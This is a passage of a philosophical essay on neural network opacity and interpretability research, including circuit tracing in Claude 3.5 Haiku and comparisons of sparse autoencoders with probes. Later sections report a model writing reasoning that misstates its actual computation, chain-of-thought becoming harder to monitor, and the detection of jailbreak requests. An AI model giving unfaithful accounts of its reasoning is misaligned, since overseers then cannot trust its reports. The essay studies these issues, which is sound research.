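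The three properties therefore do not make training opaque by themselves. The size of real networks also matters. They have millions of weights or more, and whether that is too many depends on who is trying to understand them, so human cognitive limits seem to be part of the explanation after all.

### What gases suggest about a coarser description

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody could follow their paths, because tiny differences in how two molecules collide soon lead to quite different paths. Yet it is easy to predict that heating a sealed bottle of air from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise the pressure by 10 percent. Statistical mechanics explains that pressure is an average over an enormous number of collisions, so the differences between individual molecules cancel out almost completely.

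The behavior of the population formula is also easier to describe coarsely than in detail. Knowing the starting value to only two decimal places is not enough to predict the hundredth value, but for almost every starting value, a third of the values will be below 0.25 in the long run.

Stein and Raidl accept that a coarser description may succeed where a detailed one fails. They mention that biologists have equations for populations of predators and prey, though not for every hunt, and suggest that finding the right level of description for machine learning "might be a promising route". This is hard to reconcile with their remark that research on reducing opacity, except by building interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

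In fact, one of their own examples already has a coarse explanation. The network that failed to learn with one distribution of starting weights comes from a 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues, who trained networks of up to 30 layers with units that return 0 whenever their weighted sum is negative. These units remove about half of the signal in each layer, measured by its average square. With the older way of choosing the weights, after 30 layers only

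(1/2)³⁰ ≈ 0.000000001

of it was left, which was too little to learn from. He and colleagues doubled the variance of the starting weights to compensate, and the network learned. They did not need to know the value of any particular weight.

Koh and Liang's altered image also looks less mysterious once one knows how they made it. They estimated how each training image affects a classifier's predictions, and used those estimates to work out which pixels to change. Someone could have anticipated the effect with the right calculation, though not by looking at the image.

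Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the rapid oscillations that weights often go through in training. After averaging these out, they could often use an equation to predict the remaining path quite accurately. Stein and Raidl cite this work as evidence that training is hard to analyse, which it is, but the work also suggests that researchers can make progress by ignoring some of the detail.

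The comparison with gases is limited because swapping the positions and speeds of two molecules of the same gas changes nothing, whereas swapping two weights in a trained network may ruin it. A theory of averages can explain how fast a network learns or how large its errors will be, but it may not help anyone find out what a particular network treats as a sign of cancer. That is a question about prediction opacity, about which Humphreys had a separate worry.

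### Representations that match no human concept

Humphreys's early arguments were about the number of steps in a computation. In a 2017 paper with Rafael Alvarado, he considered what a network's internal states represent. Ratti quotes their suggestion that opaque representations have features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", so that some of them might be "permanently unknowable". In 2021 Humphreys called this representational opacity. He described the representations in deep networks as implicit, because people have to infer what they refer to and often don't know how. He also described them as distributed, because many units together represent one feature and each unit helps to represent many features.

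A distributed representation is not necessarily unreadable. Suppose a network represents an object's size a and brightness b with two units, whose values are

u₁ = a + b and u₂ = a − b.

Half of u₁ + u₂ is the size and half of u₁ − u₂ is the brightness, so someone who knows how to combine the units can read both, even though neither unit alone stands for either. Interpretation is harder when no combination corresponds to anything people have a word for. Wetzel and colleagues point out that a person could learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit does to track them, and still find the features "inscrutable or gerrymandered". An example would be a feature present only in pictures of wheels, the ears of certain dogs and the edges of coins.

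Ratti replies, much as Greif would, that opacity matters only for some goals. He thinks biologists cannot get a mechanistic explanation of a cancer from a large machine-learning model, but can use the model to sort tumours into types and check the results against clinical and laboratory measurements. This is a good argument against the view that opaque networks push people out of science, but it does not show that anyone can make the networks less opaque. Ratti seems at least as pessimistic as Humphreys about mechanistic explanation.

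A better reply to Humphreys is that people can learn new concepts. Nobody had a word for entropy before 1865, but physics students now learn to use the concept in a few weeks. So even if a network's representation matches no existing human concept, it is permanently unknowable only if people cannot learn it.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to test this, because people have studied it for centuries and programs now play it far better than any human. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can nonetheless be recovered from its network. Other networks seem to depart further from human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that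 plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to people. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers compared the activity z⁺ of the network along a preferred continuation with its activity z⁻ along a worse one. They defined a candidate concept as a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer, for which

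v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every position they compared (or the reverse, for plans that avoid something). Among the lists that met this condition, they chose one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave most of the numbers at zero.

Many of these candidates might be useless or already familiar. The researchers therefore tested whether another network improved faster at relevant positions when it studied examples of each concept. They also checked whether the concept contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. The filtering removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

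In one example, White's queen and rooks are close to the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers found it hard to name the concept without oversimplifying it, so they taught it with examples rather than definitions.

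Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. They then studied puzzles alongside AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores measured how often they found AlphaZero's moves.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, and their average rose from 24 to about 47 percent. But the tests were small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved only one more the second time. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer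 in AlphaZero* (2025), says the results "suggest" an improvement.

Even if the improvement is real, the experiment can't show that people could learn every concept in the network. The researchers chose concepts that another network could learn, and looked only for ones that fit their simple formula. The filtering doesn't show that the rejected 97.6 percent were beyond human understanding either, since nobody tried to teach them to a human and many may not have been real concepts. A player may also learn to find AlphaZero's moves without knowing how its network represents the position.

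Still, the experiment makes Humphreys's suggestion a less convincing reason to expect failure, because it gives some evidence that people can learn from representations they had no name for. Supporting the stronger claim would require an example of a useful representation that people had seriously tried and failed to learn.

### Searching for circuits

Many researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a small group of its units that is responsible for some behaviour. In the simplest version, they look for a group that gives the same output when the rest of the network is switched off. If a network has 100 components, each of which can be in the group or out of it, there are

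2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

possible groups. A supercomputer that could test 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 40,000 years. Limiting the search to groups of five or fewer reduces the number to about 79 million, which is easy. But in a network with a million components there are roughly 8 × 10²⁷ groups of five.

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to arrange 100 names, but a laptop can alphabetize them almost instantly because it does not have to try every arrangement. The question is whether there is a similar shortcut for finding circuits.

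Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a neural network that produce a given behaviour, are NP-hard. One version asks for a circuit with no more than a set number of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for one particular input. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Keeping the network shallow does not generally help, and for many versions even an approximate answer is hard to find.

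If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as computer scientists believe, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for all networks. They do not show that any particular network is hard to analyse. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve NP-hard problems with very large numbers of variables, because the cases they meet have a structure that makes them easier. Trained networks may have such structure too. Wetzel and colleagues report that training often leads deep networks to simple representations, even when the networks are complex.

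Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because researchers know too little about real networks to assume they are easier than the worst case. They also cite experiments in which existing methods found circuits that matched a network on the inputs tested but not on others. These results are a reasonable warning, but the methods may have failed because they were poor rather than because the networks were hard.

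They also show that some less ambitious searches are easy. Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it needs, rather than for the smallest possible circuit. In a network of 100 neurons, researchers can list the neurons in any order and test the first 50. If these reproduce the behaviour, they test the first 25 next, and if not, the first 75. By continuing to halve the range, they will find within seven tests a point where adding one more neuron makes the circuit work. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons it does not need, but it will stop working if that last neuron is removed.

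People may not need the smallest circuit. A researcher could find it and still not understand what it does, or learn a great deal from one that is slightly larger.

### Limits on feature attribution

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a different kind of result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). A feature attribution method assigns each of a model's inputs a number meant to show how much that input contributed to the output. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for some baseline case. It is linear if, roughly, the numbers for a sum of two models are the sums of the numbers for each. The popular methods Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, the averaging rule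 that would divide the 5 °C error equally between sub-models A and B.

The difficulty already appears with a single input. Suppose a bank uses one of two models to score applicants by income x,

f(x) = x or g(x) = x(3 − 2x),

and the baseline is an income of 0, for which both give a score of 0. An applicant with an income of 1 gets a score of 1 from either model, so any complete method has to credit her income with exactly 1. She wants to know whether earning a little more would improve her score. With an income of 1.1, f gives her 1.1 but g gives her only 0.88. The attribution is the same for both models, so it cannot tell her which way her score would move.

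Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like the applicant's. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads an attribution as advice. But the bank can easily answer her question without an attribution, by entering an income of 1.1 and looking at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

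### Who could overcome the opacity

None of these arguments shows that a network must be opaque to every possible reasoner. Turing's proof does not show this, because an ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations and always stops. A reasoner with unlimited time could track how every weight changes during training and test every possible circuit.

Stein and Raidl's argument is about human limits, although they deny that cognitive limits cause the opacity. People will probably never understand how the individual weights of a large network change during training. For coarser questions, such as why a network fails to learn, the work of He and colleagues suggests that the obstacle is the lack of a good theory, and researchers may find one. Humphreys's suggestion about unknowable representations is also a claim about humans, but so far it is only a possibility.

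The results on circuits also concern what people can do in the time they have, even with the help of computers. They give strong reason to think that, for some networks, no search will find the smallest circuit in that time. For a network that somebody has trained, the search may be feasible but require a lot of computation, and the only way to find out is to try. No one can get around the theorems on feature attribution, but they limit only certain methods. When a few more runs of the model would answer the question, the opacity that these methods leave is of the weakest kind.

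## How much of a language model researchers have explained

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have looked for circuits in language models, which are among the largest neural networks. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. Its two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and the layers between them, which process the information at each position. These models are a hard test for Creel's view that researchers can make a model more transparent even when they cannot make it fully transparent.

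### More features than units

A typical unit in a language model responds to several unrelated things, which complicates the obvious approach of starting with single units. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has units. A feature is something the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers also use "feature" for the internal pattern that represents this, and so confuse what the network represents with how it represents it.

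Suppose a network has only two units but needs three features. It can give each feature its own pattern of activity,

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87),

which are three arrows pointing 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, multiply the activity of each unit by the matching number in the pattern, add the results and treat anything negative as zero. If only the first feature is present, this gives 1 for the first and 0 for the others, which is correct. If the first two are present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and nothing is left. So the trick works only when few features are present at once, but most texts are about only a few things.

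In the earlier example of size and brightness, two units gave two numbers, and anyone could solve for both. Algebra alone can't recover three numbers from two. A sparse autoencoder gets round this by assuming that most features are absent. Like the autoencoders at CMS, it learns to rebuild its input, but it passes the input through a much longer list of numbers instead of a shorter one. Training makes

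rebuilding error + λ · (activity in the list)

as small as possible, where λ sets the penalty for using many entries at once. Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers look at the texts that activate it most and give it a label.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with these candidates, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. The method may work better on real models, but a clear label is not enough to show that a feature is genuine.

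### Testing a feature by changing it

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a candidate feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the team's tests in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The feature was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest activity only for this bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers artificially raised its activity, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. For example, it answered "the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

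The last test matters most because a network can contain information without using it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives an example from grammar. Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. To learn whether the model relies on this information, they had to erase it, and the model then got worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Climate scientists test a suspected cloud scheme in much the same way.

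### A readable substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Knowing a model's features is not enough to explain an answer, because one also has to know how they act on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. It works roughly as follows:

1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the layers between the attention layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, their largest version had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token on average.
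2. They put these features in place of the layers they imitate. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For one particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add whatever corrections make the replacement match it exactly. The corrections are "error nodes", and nobody can interpret them.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw this as a network of arrows, the attribution graph.
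5. They remove the parts that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
6. They label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

Without the corrections in step 3, the imitation is rough. In a smaller test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the cases. (These were cases where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, so the test left out the easy ones.)

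In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the incomplete sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path through Texas was only part of the mechanism.

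Other researchers can try this on models whose weights are public, because Anthropic released its software in May 2025 and described it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. According to *ADAG* (2026), researchers have found very similar steps for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, another company's model. *ADAG* also automates the grouping and labelling, which people had done by hand.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

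When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the answer at around 92. Another group handles only the last digits, and includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes answers that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues can explain why the model needs this middle step. Before its threshold, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, say p(a) + q(b). Whatever p and q are,

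[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive. So a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Like Euler's account of the bridges, this explains why something is impossible, and it holds for any network with this kind of unit.

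Changing the features mostly had the expected effect. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. When they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active outside arithmetic problems, in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 1,959 to the journal's volume number gives the year, which is 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

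This is a gain in functional transparency, because the researchers learned part of a general rule. They could also plot what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which nobody can do for features about something like politeness. They still made mistakes. For example, judging by sample texts alone, they had mistaken a feature for the pair 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5.

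Anyone with the weights can already log every number in a run. The graph for a single prompt also shows how the parts worked together in that run, so it provides some structural transparency for that one prompt.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts, so this rough figure doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of what Haiku does. They say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

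Some failures occur because the method copies the model's attention patterns instead of explaining them. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

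In another test, a user asked in scrambled spelling for a program to steal passwords, and the model refused. The graph showed almost nothing but error nodes for the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a model may answer only because something has switched off the features that would have made it decline.

The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but each feature they found covered only some. In larger versions of the replacement, the features were even narrower.

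The most worrying limit is that the replacement model may reach the right answer in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in much the same direction (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. They also held the attention patterns fixed while changing features in the original model, so their tests did not show what would have happened if those patterns could change.

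None of this meets Humphreys's standard. A model with 8 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B, performs roughly 16 billion operations for each token, and checking them at one per second would take a person about 500 years. A pruned graph often has tens of thousands of arrows, and at the same rate a person could look at 20,000 of them in under six hours. But that person would be examining the replacement model, not the original, with the attention patterns taken as given and some of the inputs unexplained.

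The graph provides something like the analytic understanding that Lenhard and Winsberg's standard calls for, but only of a replacement model and only on one prompt. It assigns each feature a definite contribution, and the contributions add up exactly because the researchers designed the replacement that way and froze the parts that would have made features interact. Similarly, nobody could divide the 5 °C error between sub-models A and B, but it would be easy to divide the error of a simplified model in which A and B did not affect each other. Researchers have to test case by case how far this understanding carries over to the original model.

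### A model's account of its own arithmetic

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match its computation, although it is much easier to obtain than a graph. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the method schoolchildren use, but the graph for this prompt contained the same features as before. Explaining addition is a separate skill from adding, and the model had learned it from texts in which people explain addition.

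Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another program read it, to look for mistakes and misconduct. If the text were accurate, it would provide a kind of run transparency that anyone could use. The text has some connection with the answer, since the model reads what it has already written as it continues. But Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which the model started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it, while the written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, so developers cannot assume that such text will stay as useful as it has been.

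### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests included a "jailbreak", a passage meant to trick the model into complying. The team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which researchers train on labelled examples. The probe works like a single perceptron unit that takes the model's internal activity as input.

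The researchers trained the methods on about 4,000 requests, then tested them on different requests with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The linear probe was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about twenty features fitted them but did clearly worse on the new requests. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it worked from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

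The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and doubted that related methods, including the kind Anthropic uses, would transform the field soon. They were no longer sure that a model has a set of "true" concepts to be found.

Sparse autoencoders did help the team in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant details, such as whether a request ended with a bracket. The team then cleaned up the data. Finding such differences counts as run transparency in Creel's broad sense, which includes knowledge of the data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well.

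I think these results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to explore. To train a probe for harmful intent, a researcher must first think of the concept and label examples of it. The probe then shows that the information is in the network, but not how the network produces or uses it, so it adds little to any of Creel's three kinds of transparency. A sparse autoencoder, however, can reveal something nobody thought to look for, like the feature for 6 and 9 in a journal reference. The DeepMind team also expected sparse autoencoders to remain useful for investigating strange behaviour.

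### Useful results or complete circuits

Researchers now disagree about what to aim for. According to *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, favours a pragmatic approach: working on real models and judging progress by results, even if understanding is partial. Leo Gao defends a more ambitious approach. He wants to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects such understanding to carry over better when models change.

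Under the pragmatic approach, people may mistake a useful tool for an explanation. Some researchers train a second model to read the first one's internal activity and answer questions about it in ordinary language. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the answer. Such a tool might report that the first model was thinking about being tested when it was not. The tool could still be a good warning system if its reports were usually right. Its users would then be trusting it for its reliability, as Durán and Formanek recommend, but the first model would be no more transparent.

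In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to read from the start. They trained models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. A reader can often see what a unit does when it receives input from four others instead of a thousand. For some simple tasks, the researchers found small circuits that they could follow from beginning to end. This is the clearest gain in structural transparency, but the models could do less as more weights were set to zero. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while ordinary language models have billions, so for now a readable model is much weaker than an ordinary one.

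Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the whole attempt is misguided and reductionist, and that researchers should study such complex systems from the top down. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism in a footnote. A biologist can look for mechanisms in a cell, an organ or a whole animal, and she need not treat the smallest parts as the most important. This answers the philosophical objection but not the practical one, that researchers may spend years on small parts and learn less than they would from a coarser description, as a physicist would if she studied a gas one molecule at a time. The linear probe's success is some evidence for that worry.

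### What the findings explain

Williams and colleagues also question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them predict and change the network's behaviour, and that different purposes may need different divisions. If so, it is not a serious failure that larger replacements produce narrower features. Lenhard and Winsberg's demand to know each part's contribution would then have no single answer, because the contributions would depend on how researchers divided the network.

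Another dispute is whether findings about a model's internals can show that it believes or understands anything. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a patient who was thirty weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side. They asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. The description never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, but features representing it were active and led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about poor appetite, which fits the other likely diagnosis, a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as evidence that the model reached its answer by a process resembling understanding rather than by superficial association.

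Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to go further and interpret a system's mechanisms as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence, because people explain one another in these terms. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think the present methods are too fragile for this. One probe seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but it had been trained on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. A probe for truth might instead be detecting what people commonly believe, because the two usually coincide.

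They also point out that people can act on a claim without believing it. A lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted in court while privately doubting it. To find out whether she believes it, one would watch what she says in other settings and see whether new evidence or higher stakes change it. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe can distinguish belief from such an assumption, and want researchers to test behaviour across many settings as well as use internal methods.

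Williams and colleagues also think that mechanisms have to be studied together with behaviour, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The finding about pre-eclampsia doesn't depend on what counts as a belief. Suppressing certain features changed the model's answer in a medically sensible way, and an engineer could use that fact.

But she would need many such cases before she relied on it, and some are explained less clearly. Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a description of a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a blocked heart artery helped to produce this excellent question, but they received only weak input from any of the symptoms in the description, and the graph did not clearly show what had activated them.
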